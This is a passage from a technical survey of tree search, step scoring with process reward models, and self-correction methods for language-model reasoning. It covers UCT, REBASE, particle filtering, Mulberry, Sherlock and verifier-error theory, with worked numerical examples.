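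Selection has to balance children that have done well against children with few trials. The usual rule is the upper confidence bound applied to trees, or UCT, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, give as

UCT(*s*) = *Q*(*s*) + *c* √( ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*s*) )

*Q*(*s*) is the average result for child *s*, *N*(*s*) and *N*(parent) are the numbers of visits to the child and its parent, and *c* sets how strongly the search favors exploration. The search moves to the child with the highest UCT score. A child with no visits has an infinite score, so the search normally tries it first.

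Suppose a parent has 5 visits and *c* is 1.4. One child has an average of 0.6 after 4 visits, and the other has 0.4 after 1 visit.

- First child: 0.6 + 1.4 × √(ln 5 / 4) ≈ 0.6 + 0.89 = 1.49
- Second child: 0.4 + 1.4 × √(ln 5 / 1) ≈ 0.4 + 1.78 = 2.18

The search picks the second child despite its lower average, because one visit is little evidence of its value. If that child keeps returning 0.4, the search visits it twice and then goes back to the first child, whose UCT is by then 1.58, compared with 1.53 for the second.

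Backpropagation updates the average with each new result *V*. Once the visit count has gone up by one, the new average is

*Q* ← ((*N* − 1) *Q* + *V*) / *N*

If the first child's fifth visit returns 0.9, its average rises from 0.6 to (4 × 0.6 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.66.

The search uses the PRM in the evaluation phase, in one of two ways. Cinquin and colleagues complete each solution with a rollout and have the PRM score only the finished text. Wu and colleagues skip the rollout and use the PRM's score for the new step as *V*. Their searches expand the root into 4, 8 or 16 children and every other selected node into 2, with 32, 64 or 128 expansions in total. Direct scoring uses fewer tokens than a rollout, but it depends on how well the PRM can score an unfinished solution.

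With rollouts, the search in the example tree favours the better step, B, if the PRM gives low scores to bad solutions once they are complete. Step A's high initial score has no effect. A's rollouts end in wrong answers, and if the PRM scores those solutions at around 0.2, A's average falls and the visits shift to B.

A search can pass results up the tree by taking their average or their maximum. If three trials from a node return 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.37 and the maximum is 0.9. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for code, where the search needs to find only one program that passes reliable tests, and the average for mathematics, where a single high score may be a scoring error.

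*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* questions whether a search with a trained PRM needs the exploration term, arguing that exploration mainly helps a system learn values and a trained PRM has already learned them. This argument holds if the PRM's values are accurate. If A's score is wrong, however, the search reaches B only with some exploration.

### Looking further ahead

Lookahead search, from the same paper, changes how beam search scores a step. The policy first continues from the step for up to *k* more steps, always choosing the most likely token. The PRM then scores the end of this continuation, and the search assigns that score to the original step. Ordinary beam search is the case *k* = 0.

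In the example, suppose the PRM's score falls to 0.3 two steps after A but stays at 0.7 after B. With *k* = 2, even a greedy search would choose B. Looking ahead requires extra generation, so the paper counts a search over *N* prefixes as *N* × (*k* + 1) samples. With *k* = 3, a search over 64 prefixes uses as much of the budget as 256 complete solutions.

### Dividing the budget

Beam search makes a sharp cut: a prefix just above the threshold gets the same share of the budget as the best one, and a prefix just below it gets nothing. REBASE, short for reward balanced search, divides the budget according to the scores instead. Wu and colleagues set the number of next steps for prefix *j* to

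*W*ⱼ = round( *B* × *e*^(*R*ⱼ/*T*) / Σₖ *e*^(*R*ₖ/*T*) )

*R*ⱼ is the prefix's PRM score, *B* is the number of next steps available at this depth, and *T* is a temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all of these steps to the highest-scoring prefix, and a high one divides them almost evenly among the prefixes. The search uses no rollouts, and it ends with about *N* solutions because each finished solution reduces *B* by one. The table shows how 20 next steps are divided among the three first steps in the example.

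| First step | PRM score | Greedy | Beam of width two | REBASE, *T* = 0.1 | REBASE, *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 8 |
| B (can reach the answer) | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Wu and colleagues used *T* = 0.1, so B stays in the search here but gets only a tenth of the budget. *ETS* (2025), a paper on speeding up tree search, reports that REBASE produces more varied solutions than standard beam search.

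To keep one step from taking over the beam, Hugging Face's diverse verifier tree search splits the search into *N*/*M* separate subtrees. It searches each one greedily, sampling *M* next steps and keeping the highest-scoring one, so prefixes compete only within their own subtree. If A and B start in different subtrees, B survives whatever A scores, but if they start in the same one, A eliminates B at once.

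Particle filtering, a statistical method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, makes the selection random. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) treats each of *N* prefixes as a "particle". After every step, it draws *N* new particles from the current ones, with replacement, each with probability proportional to *e* raised to its PRM score. A high-scoring prefix will usually be drawn several times, and a low-scoring one may be drawn once or not at all. REBASE with *T* = 1 uses the same proportions but fixes the number of continuations each prefix gets instead of drawing it at random.

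Puri and colleagues argue that beam search treats the PRM's scores as exact, so an error in the top score misdirects the whole search, while random draws favor high-scoring prefixes without always choosing them. But random draws can also eliminate a good prefix. In the example, B has a 32% chance of being picked in each draw, so with four particles it disappears 21% of the time. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, 2025) traces a related failure to PRMs that are overconfident early in a solution. A few prefixes with inflated scores soon crowd out the rest, especially when the budget is small. Giannone's method measures the diversity of the particles during the search and evens out the sampling probabilities when diversity drops. It also considers the prefixes that could follow each particle, much as lookahead search does.

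These methods can keep only alternatives that the policy proposes. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* that reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of those proposals.

### Choosing the kind of step

So far, the candidates for a next step have all been different samples from the same prompt. A search can get more varied candidates by also choosing what kind of step to take. The rStar system, which Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, has five types of action, each with its own prompt:

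- write one more step of reasoning
- write all the remaining steps up to the answer
- pose the next sub-question and answer it
- answer the last sub-question again, with more detailed reasoning
- rephrase the problem, listing all its conditions

Some actions are possible only at certain points. The system can answer a sub-question again only after it has posed one, and it can rephrase the problem only at the start. Each edge of the tree represents an action, and the node below it holds the text that action produced. MCTS chooses among actions with UCT, so it may favor sub-questions on one problem and rephrasing on another, depending on which works well there.

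Qi and colleagues tested the action types on 200 GSM8K questions with LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy was 70.5% with sub-questions alone. It rose to 72.5% when they added rephrasing, then to 73.5% with re-answering, 74.0% with writing out all the remaining steps, and 75.0% with single steps. The total gain was nine questions, and the last three additions contributed only one or two questions each, so the test is better evidence for using a mix of actions than for any particular one.

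rStar doesn't use a PRM. Qi and colleagues found that small models judged their own steps almost at random, and they wanted to avoid training a separate scorer. The reward for a finished solution is instead the level of agreement on its answer. If six of eight solutions give the same answer, for example, each of the six earns 0.75, and backpropagation credits that amount to every step on its path. To choose the final solution, rStar gives a second small model the opening steps of each candidate and has it complete the rest. Candidates for which both models reach the same answer are more likely to be right. As in majority voting, a mistake that most solutions share does well.

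A search can combine typed actions with step scores, because the action type affects what the policy writes and the PRM can score the resulting text like any other step. An action can even rewrite an entire solution. Wei and colleagues describe LLaMA-Berry as a search in which every node is a complete solution and every edge is a revision.

### What a search costs

Wei and colleagues propose reporting four quantities for every search: the policy's compute, the scorer's compute, the cost of any outside checks such as running code, and the elapsed time. They approximate the total compute for a problem as

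*C* ≈ 2 *P*ₚ *T*ₚ + 2 *P*ₑ *T*ₑ + *C*ᵥ

*P*ₚ and *P*ₑ are the parameter counts of the policy and the scorer, *T*ₚ and *T*ₑ are the numbers of tokens each processes, and *C*ᵥ is the compute used by the outside checks. The factor of 2 appears because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token.

**Generated tokens.** Cinquin and colleagues counted the tokens that each method generated across their 23 problem sets, using a policy with 7 billion parameters.

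| Method | Tokens generated | Relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 6 next steps | 56 million | 0.7 |
| Best-of-8 | 82 million | 1.0 |
| Greedy, 20 next steps | 187 million | 2.3 |
| Beam, 4 prefixes, 6 next steps each | 202–210 million | 2.5–2.6 |
| Best-first, 8 next steps | 652–680 million | 8.0–8.3 |
| MCTS, 8 next steps | 894 million | 10.9 |

The beam search generates 24 steps at each level, three times as many as best-of-8, which roughly matches the count. Wu and colleagues explain that MCTS uses so much compute because much of the text it generates only helps estimate a node's value and never becomes part of a candidate answer. They also found that MCTS leaves many solutions unfinished, so fewer are available for the final vote.

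If the process reward model (PRM) is as large as the policy and reads every token once, scoring doubles the compute. Wei and colleagues suggest using 20–30% of the total compute for evaluation. By their formula, a PRM that reads each token once must then be between a quarter and a little under half the size of the policy.

If the PRM scores every prefix from scratch, a solution with ten steps of 100 tokens each requires it to process 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 tokens, although the solution has only 1,000. Prefix caching avoids this by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. It also reduces the policy's computation, since all the branches that grow from a prefix can share one stored copy. Puri and colleagues estimate that, with caching, generation in particle filtering with *N* particles takes about as much compute as generating *N* complete answers.

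Published compute totals can omit the compute used by the reward model. Wu and colleagues list the same compute for a majority vote over 32 solutions, which needs no reward model, as for best-of-32, which needs one. Their reward model has 34 billion parameters, so with a 7-billion-parameter policy, scoring a token takes almost five times as much compute as generating it. The omission has little effect on a comparison between best-of-N and a search when the PRM reads a similar amount of text in both, but it understates the compute of any method that uses a PRM relative to majority voting.

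**Waiting time.** A beam search can't compare the scores of the steps in a round until every step is complete. Suppose it writes four steps in parallel, of 40, 60, 80 and 200 tokens. The round lasts as long as the 200-token step, so the hardware produces 380 tokens in the time it could have produced 800. This loss recurs in every round, while independent solutions only have to wait for one another at the end. Researchers who build systems for running language models now treat this as a separate problem, and *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) measures how much of a beam search's running time is spent waiting.

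### Making search cheaper

One way to save tokens is to branch only where the policy is uncertain. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty by the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy, *H*, is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. EDU sampling branches where *H* is greater than 1.0. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 and three give 1.10, so a branch requires at least three plausible continuations. The method follows the two most likely tokens, then extends each branch with the most likely token at each position until the next uncertain point. A step is therefore the text between two uncertain points, rather than a line or a paragraph.

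Cao and colleagues compared EDU sampling with ordinary random sampling, using their 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among the finished solutions in both cases. On MATH, EDU sampling reached 57.4% accuracy with an average of 2,988 tokens, while random sampling reached 57.2% with 4,338, a saving of 31%. On a set of olympiad problems, EDU sampling reached 21.7% with 1,107 tokens, while random sampling reached 19.4% with 1,655, a saving of 33%. In this basic version, the PRM does not affect where the tree grows. A second version uses the PRM to cut off any branch that scores below 0.2. Cao and colleagues chose that threshold because a higher one could remove correct answers early and a lower one saved few tokens.

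The search can also adjust its compute budget to the scores of competing steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) adds a rule to REBASE that measures the uncertainty among next steps that share a parent. When the uncertainty is low, the search keeps only the few best steps and gives them a smaller budget. Otherwise, it uses REBASE's allocation unchanged.

Other methods reduce the computation needed for scoring. Some recent PRMs write out a long chain of reasoning about each step before they score it, which makes them more accurate but very slow. *GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) treats the choice of which steps to check as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice of which slot machine to play next. The system checks a few steps, estimates how good each candidate solution is, and then runs more checks where they will best separate the top candidates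 from the rest. It also shares information between related steps in different solutions. In tests on three mathematics benchmarks, GICA was as accurate as checking every step. It needed 4.6 times fewer scorer calls and 4.5 times less running time than competing bandit methods, but these ratios do not show how much it saves over checking every step.

A scorer can also work without reading the text. As the policy writes, it computes hidden states, long lists of numbers that carry some information about whether its answer is correct. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) feeds the hidden states from the end of each reasoning step to a network with about 2 million parameters, trained only on whether final answers were right. This network matched or beat a text-reading scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of policy and dataset. Both are far smaller than the PRMs that guide most searches,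 which have 7 billion or more parameters. *HSRM* uses its network only to rank finished solutions. Because hidden states are available after every step, the same approach could in principle score prefixes during a search with almost no extra computation, but a network trained to rank complete solutions may not be good at judging partial ones.

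## From an incorrect step to a correct continuation

There are three ways to get from a wrong step to a correct solution. Resampling discards the step and has the policy write another one from the same prefix. Reflection keeps the step and adds a new one that points out the error and corrects it. After the search has finished, splicing joins the wrong step to a correct one from another branch, and a model trains on the combined text so that it learns to make such corrections unprompted.

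In the earlier rectangle problem, the length is twice the width *w* and the perimeter is 36. The policy correctly finds that 6*w* = 36 but then writes "So *w* = 9", which leads to an area of 162 instead of 72.

| Route | Text after "6*w* = 36" |
|---|---|
| No correction | So *w* = 9. The area is 9 × 18 = 162. |
| Resampling | So *w* = 6. The area is 6 × 12 = 72. |
| Reflection | So *w* = 9. But 6 × 9 is 54, not 36, so *w* must be 6. The area is 6 × 12 = 72. |
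| Splicing | So *w* = 9. That step was wrong, so let's redo it. So *w* = 6. The area is 6 × 12 = 72. |

With resampling, the mistake can't affect later steps, but the policy makes its new attempt without information about what went wrong and may repeat the error. With reflection, the policy can use the failed attempt if it identifies the error. The spliced text looks much like the reflective text, but the policy didn't find the error. The program used the finished search to identify which branch had led to the correct answer.

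### Resampling from the last good prefix

The searches described so far all resample, replacing low-scoring steps with alternatives. They need a verifier that can tell right steps from wrong ones, and Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out how reliable that verifier has to be. The reflection in their title is a form of resampling in which a model checks each step it writes and tries again if the step fails.

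In their simplified setting, a solution needs *n* steps. The policy writes a right step, one from which the correct answer is still reachable, with probability μ. The verifier rejects a right step with probability *e*₋ and accepts a wrong one with probability *e*₊. After a rejection the policy tries again, and an accepted mistake makes the correct answer unreachable. The probability that an accepted step is right is then

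μ(1 − *e*₋) / [ μ(1 − *e*₋) + (1 − μ)*e*₊ ]

and the accuracy on the whole problem is this number to the power *n*. Without a verifier it is μⁿ.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and μ is 0.9, so the policy alone solves it 35% of the time. A rather poor verifier, which rejects 30% of correct steps and accepts 40% of incorrect ones, raises this to 54%, and the policy must generate about 15 candidate steps to get ten accepted. If the verifier accepted only 20% of incorrect steps, accuracy would be 73%. If it accepted 40% of incorrect steps but rejected 60% of correct ones, accuracy would fall back to 35% and the policy would need 25 candidates.

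Yu and colleagues prove that resampling helps whenever *e*₋ + *e*₊ is less than 1, so the verifier only has to beat random guessing. The proof assumes unlimited attempts, each with the same chance of success. In practice, a policy that has just failed at a step is probably facing a hard one and is more likely to fail again. Yu and colleagues show that the verifier then has to meet a stricter limit on how many correct steps it rejects.

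If several attempts in a row fail, the mistake may be in an earlier step. Yu and colleagues therefore also tried a trace-back search, which allows *m* attempts at each prefix and, if the verifier rejects them all, discards the previous step too. On long problems, this beats plain resampling only if *m* is large enough and the verifier rejects steps more often after an undetected mistake than on a sound path. The first verifier above rejects 33% of all attempts on a sound path, so trace-back would need at least two attempts per prefix and a rejection rate above 33% after a mistake.

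To test this, they trained very small transformers, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Each model learned to write steps and to mark them right or wrong. The table shows accuracy on the harder problems of the kind the models had trained on, with numbers of six to eight digits for multiplication and 36 to 53 blank cells for Sudoku. The two error rates are for plain resampling.

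| Task and model | No checking | Resampling | Trace-back | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 1M | 52.7% | 44.6% | 35.5% | 37.6% | 3.8% |
| Multiplication, 16M | 65.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Sudoku, 4M | 5.2% | 16.9% | 45.7% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
| Sudoku, 16M | 46.9% | 57.9% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 15.4% |

The smallest multiplication model lost accuracy even though its error rates add up to only 41%, so the theorem's condition is not enough when attempts are limited. Trace-back did much better in Sudoku than in multiplication. A wrong number on a Sudoku board soon produces a visible conflict, while a mistake in a running product shows up only if the model recalculates the earlier steps. Written mathematics is probably closer to multiplication in this respect.

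Learning to check steps could also improve the steps themselves. The 1M multiplication model solved 2.0% of these problems before it learned to check and 52.7% afterwards, even with checking switched off. The 16M model did not improve in the same comparison.

A search can also start from someone else's incorrect solution. *SMRC* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) uses MCTS to correct students' homework while keeping as much of each student's reasoning as possible. The tree initially holds every subset of the student's steps, in their original order, so a four-step solution gives 16 starting prefixes. For the rectangle, a good scorer would favor the prefix with only the first two steps. A language model continues from the selected prefix, and a new step enters the tree only if it scores higher than the prefix it extends.

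To train the scorer, Zeng and colleagues build trees of solutions and label each final answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. They spread the label evenly over the steps that led to the answer. For example, if a path has four steps, a correct answer and no other labels, each step adds 0.25. The table compares the search with two methods that use the same 72-billion-parameter language model. Direct correction asks the model to fix the solution, and Self-Refine has it revise its own output over several rounds. Retention is the share of the student's correct steps that each method keeps.

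| Method | MR-GSM8K, accuracy | MR-GSM8K, retention | Real students, accuracy | Real students, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | 78.7% | 91.0% | 26.5% | 69.4% |
| Self-Refine | 86.9% | 90.4% | 35.2% | 76.6% |
| SMRC | 91.4% | 94.5% | 40.1% | 73.7% |

MR-GSM8K contains language models' faulty solutions to grade-school problems. The other set has only 158 solutions, from high-school students, so SMRC's lead over Self-Refine there is about eight solutions. The search was only slightly better than direct correction on ProcessBench (64.9% compared with 64.4%), even though it used more computation and a specially trained scorer.

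### Reflecting on the mistake

*Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao et al., 2025) makes reflection one of seven node types in a search tree, much like the typed actions in rStar, and uses MCTS to generate training solutions from this tree. When a path ends in an answer that doesn't match the known one, the search adds a reflection node that begins with the fixed prompt "Wait! something is wrong, let's think again." A language model continues from there, looks for the error and either corrects the reasoning or proposes a new answer. The search can also go back to an earlier node and regenerate the steps after it, which combines reflection with resampling.

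Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the ordinary reasoning, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes the reflections, because a model that checks its own mistake may well repeat it. In the rectangle problem, Llama would be given the full solution with its answer of 162. The prompt contains no hint of where the error is, so Llama would have to work out that the division was wrong.

This trigger works only when the correct answer is known. It can be used to create training data, but a system that answers new questions would need a verifier to decide when to reflect. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the data raised its accuracy from 47.0% to 51.4% on MATH-500 and from 10.0% to 12.4% on a block-stacking planning task. Yin and colleagues don't report a comparison without the reflection nodes, so it is unclear how much the nodes contributed to these gains.

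*PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses failed steps to warn the policy on other branches. A PRM scores every new step, and those above a high threshold go into a shared memory of successes, while those below a low threshold go into a shared memory of failures. Another model condenses both memories, and the policy receives the summary whenever it writes new steps anywhere in the tree. If "*w* = 9" scores badly on one branch, the policy gets a warning about it on another branch that has also reached 6*w* = 36. The faulty step disappears from the solution, as in resampling, but the policy still has information about what went wrong.

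On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1-mini answered 65.1% correctly with this method and 64.6% with MCTS-RAG, an earlier tree search that can look up documents. With the new method, it explored an average of 8.4 paths, down from 18.8. On the 2025 AIME problems, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters explored 2.4 paths instead of 6.7 and solved 63.3% instead of 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

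The memories seem to affect accuracy more than the size of the tree. Without either memory, accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems fell from about 82% to 77%, but the reduced versions of the system still explored only about three paths per problem. Removing the memory of successes hurt more than removing the memory of failures, so examples of good steps appear to help the policy more than warnings about bad ones.

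### Splicing a failed branch onto a successful one

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied splicing to vision-language models in *Mulberry*. They wanted to train these models to reason in explicit steps and correct themselves along the way, but found that a model searching alone tended to get stuck among similar, low-quality steps. In their method, collective Monte Carlo tree search, four models build one tree together: GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct.

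Each iteration has four phases:

- In expansion, each model writes a complete solution from the selected prefix, so one iteration adds up to four new paths.
- In error positioning, all four models rate every new step. The search averages the ratings and removes any step whose average falls below a threshold, together with everything after it.
- In backpropagation, the search updates the values and visit counts along the new paths, as in ordinary MCTS.
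- In selection, it picks the surviving step with the highest upper confidence bound as the next starting point.

This bound is the UCT score from ordinary MCTS, with one added to the child's visit count. The search stops when it finds a correct path, or after 20 iterations. Suppose GPT-4o writes "So *w* = 9. The area is 162" and Qwen2-VL-72B writes "So *w* = 6. The area is 72". If the four models give "*w* = 9" a low enough rating, the search removes both of GPT-4o's steps at once. Ordinary MCTS often adds only one step per iteration, so it would need several iterations to make the same progress. Using different models as judges also helps because models are worse at locating their own errors than one another's, as Huang and colleagues note.

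On 1,000 geometry questions, the share for which the search found a correct path rose as more models joined.

| Method | Questions with a correct path | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 58.2% | – |
| Ordinary MCTS | 63.8% | 42.1 |
| OmegaPRM's search | 66.2% | 24.3 |
| Collective search, three models | 69.7% | not reported |
| Collective search, four models | 80.2% | 12.7 |

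The largest jump came with the last model, Qwen2-VL-72B. The iteration counts understate how much compute the collective search uses, because each iteration generates up to four complete solutions and has four models rate every step. At equal compute, its lead over the other searches could be smaller.

After the search, a program creates the reflective examples. It picks a random step *s* on a successful path and finds the sibling of *s* (a step that branches from the same prefix) with the lowest upper confidence bound. It then inserts that sibling before *s*, followed by a reflection prompt stating that the previous step is wrong. The table at the start of this section shows the resulting solution when *s* is "So *w* = 6" and the sibling is "So *w* = 9".

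A low bound doesn't guarantee that the sibling is wrong. The formula adds a bonus for steps with few visits, which is useful for choosing where to search next but not for finding mistakes. Suppose the exploration constant *c* is 1 and the parent has 13 visits. A sibling with a value of 0.5 after nine visits has a bound of 1.01, while a sibling with a value of 0.2 after one visit has a bound of 1.33. The rule would label the better step as the mistake. Training on many such examples could teach a model to reject sound steps.

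The full dataset, Mulberry-260k, covers 260,000 questions with images, and the correct solutions average 7.5 steps. Huang and colleagues used only 15,000 reflective examples to avoid teaching the models to reflect too often. They fine-tuned four models on the data, including two that were not used in the search.

| Base model | In the search? | MathVista | MMMU | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
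| Qwen2-VL-2B | no | 43.0 → 51.7 | 41.1 → 42.0 | 42.5 → 47.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | no | 37.5 → 56.3 | 41.7 → 43.0 | 39.7 → 50.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | yes | 58.2 → 63.1 | 54.1 → 55.0 | 54.7 → 58.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | yes | 48.6 → 61.1 | 41.7 → 45.6 | 45.8 → 53.3 |

The gains are large on MathVista and small on MMMU, which depends more on college-level knowledge. Very little of the improvement comes from learning to correct mistakes. A model scored 50.9% on MathVista without the reflective examples and 51.7% with them. On the usual subset of 1,000 questions, that is a difference of eight questions, which is small enough to be chance. The main benefit probably comes from step-by-step solutions that GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model helped to write. Both are much stronger than the models trained on those solutions.

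*SIGMA* (2025) also uses siblings that a search would normally discard, but its final text contains no incorrect steps. A critique model compares the siblings at each point along the best path and describes their strengths and weaknesses. A revision model then uses this feedback to rewrite the best path. For the rectangle, the critique might point out that "*w* = 9" was not checked against the perimeter, and the revision might add "6 × 6 = 36, as required" to the correct solution. The resulting training text has better reasoning but no examples of recovering from an error. The two methods therefore teach different skills, and the small effect of Mulberry's reflective examples gives some reason to prefer the cleaner text.

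### Whether models correct themselves

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) tested whether vision-language models trained to reason would recover from a wrong step without help. They had another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choose an influential step in the first half of a model's own solution and make it wrong, for instance by changing a number. The vision-language model then continued from the altered step, with the image and the question still available. In one example, the image labels a triangle's side 2*x* + 1, but the altered text gives it as 2*x* − 1. The model could have noticed this by looking at the image again.

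Ding and Zhang tested LLaVA-CoT, which learned to reason from worked examples, and VL-Rethinker, which learned mainly by reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly what random guessing would give on a four-option question. They also searched the continuations for words that suggest a change of mind, such as "wait", "however" and "check". The table shows the results for 1,000 MathVista questions.

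| Model | Continuations with such a word | Correct among these | Correct, as a share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 10.4% | 27.9% | 2.9% |
| VL-Rethinker | 9.4% | 63.8% | 6.0% |

Both models rarely showed signs of noticing the error. LLaVA-CoT was about as likely to be right when it showed such signs as when it didn't. VL-Rethinker was right much more often when it did, which suggests that some of its reflections were real corrections. Counting words is a crude measure, since a model can correct a number without comment or write "however" without correcting anything. LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker are also early open models. The rates may be much higher in current frontier models, since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had already shown that reinforcement learning can produce more backtracking.

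In a second test, Ding and Zhang asked models to revise their complete answers over three rounds. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 63.2% to 63.0% for LLaVA-CoT and from 63.9% to 63.8% for a Mulberry model. Mulberry's training on 15,000 reflective examples didn't help it revise a finished answer. But it had learned to correct single steps while writing an answer, and Ding and Zhang didn't run the altered-step test on it.

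They then trained a model, Sherlock, to correct itself. Each training example pairs a good solution with a worse one. To make the worse one, they cut a solution at a random point, add noise to the image and let the model finish. Sherlock is given the worse solution and a request to improve it, and learns to prefer the good ending. Training compares only the endings, so it doesn't push the model to rewrite earlier steps that were already sound. With 20,000 labeled examples and further training on its own revisions, Sherlock reached 64.1% on the eight benchmarks, and three rounds of revision raised this to 65.4%. A majority vote over eight fresh answers gave 65.1% but took twice as long as revision.

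### Why corrections fail

All three routes fail if nothing identifies the wrong step. Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing their trained scorer with the same 14-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. Accuracy on MR-GSM8K fell from 91.4% to 52.1%, below the 78.7% that the language model achieved by correcting solutions directly, without search. An untuned 72-billion-parameter scorer also gave 52.1%, so using a larger model didn't help. With a scorer this poor, search does worse than direct correction because it leads the language model to build on the wrong prefixes.

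A model can learn the phrases of reflection without learning to find errors. Yin and colleagues saw this in small models trained on the long solutions of larger ones. On some problems, the small models kept writing "Wait" and "Alternatively" and repeated themselves without ever giving an answer. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor one solution over another, made this worse. The share of MATH-500 problems without an answer rose from 5.4% to 31.8%, and accuracy fell from 51.4% to 41.8%. On the planning task, 93.6% of problems ended without an answer.

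Yin and colleagues then reversed most of the damage by changing the training in several stages. The first, using the shortest correct solutions, made things worse on MATH-500, raising the share of unanswered problems to 46.4%. Allowing for the chance that some preference labels are wrong cut it to 15.0%, and continuing to train on good solutions at the same time cut it to 8.6%. Finally, they excluded the opening text shared by the good and bad solutions, so the model learned only from where they differed. This left 5.8% of problems unanswered and brought accuracy back to 51.0%.

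**Spoiled answers.** Revision can turn a correct step or answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of questions, and revision fixes a share *a* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. Revision then improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*)*a* > *pb*

At 64% accuracy, close to Sherlock's, *a* has to be at least 1.8 times *b*. At 90%, it has to be at least nine times *b*, so a more accurate model has to be more selective about what it changes. Poor critiques make this harder. When Sherlock revised its answers using comments from two weaker critic models, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.9% with one and 63.2% with the other, while comments from a stronger critic raised it to 64.9%.

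Reinforcement learning can make a model reject fewer correct steps without making it better at checking. In the 4M multiplication model of Yu and colleagues, training cut the share of correct steps rejected from 23.6% to 1.8% but raised the share of wrong steps accepted from 2.4% to 55.5%. Accuracy with resampling rose from 62.2% to 77.0%, mostly because the model wrote better steps, while the benefit of checking fell from 5.3 points to 3.4.

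Yu and colleagues then let a model choose when to check its steps, and replaced its verdicts with expert verdicts that had a fixed error rate. The model learned to check about 60% of its steps when 10% of correct steps were rejected, but stopped checking when 40% were rejected.

An outside verifier can help keep a model from changing right answers to wrong ones by deciding when it should stop revising. On MathVista, Sherlock scored 52.0% with its first answer and 54.0% after three rounds of revision, which took 13.2 GPU-hours. Ding and Zhang added a verifier that ended the revisions as soon as it accepted an answer and otherwise passed its criticism to Sherlock. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and the time fell to 8.7 GPU-hours. Part of the gain may come from the criticism, since they didn't test the stopping rule alone.

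## What theory predicts when the scorer makes mistakes

In principle, step scores can greatly reduce sampling. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and half of the steps the policy proposes can still lead to the correct answer. A complete solution is then right about once in 2²⁰ attempts, or one in a million. With exact values, a search can drop a bad step as soon as the policy writes it. It then needs two proposals per step on average, or about 40 sampled steps in total, compared with about 20 million when sampling complete solutions.

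*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) expresses this argument with two ratios, which it calls coverage coefficients ("coverage" here doesn't mean pass@N). The first is how many times more likely a complete solution would become if the policy wrote only correct solutions, and the second is the same ratio for a single step. In the example, they are 2²⁰ and 2. The compute needed to sample whole solutions grows with the first ratio, while the compute needed to sample step by step with exact values grows with the second multiplied by the number of steps. The paper also proves that methods which check only finished solutions can't, in general, avoid the dependence on the first ratio.

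The saving is large only on problems that the policy almost never solves. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, the ratio for complete solutions is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and a few samples are enough. Exact values are also hard to get. After the first good step in the 20-step example, the value is still only 1 in 524,288, so estimating it would take more than half a million rollouts. In practice the scores have to come from a model trained on other problems, and that model makes mistakes.

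### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues study a sampler that picks each next step with probability proportional to the policy's probability for the step times the score of the resulting prefix. If every score equals the prefix's true value, the sampler draws solutions from the policy's distribution conditioned on the solution being correct.

Their example uses strings of *H* letters. The policy draws each letter uniformly from a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. After *h* letters without a c, the value is (2/3)^(*H*−*h*). Suppose the scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The sampler still never picks c, but it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

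In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two a's to the expected 50. The number of a's normally varies by about five, so the bias is hard to see. In a string of 10,000 letters, the sampler writes about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, and the normal variation is only 50, so almost none of its strings look like typical correct ones. For a relative error of ε, the distortion grows roughly as ε√*H* until it is nearly complete.

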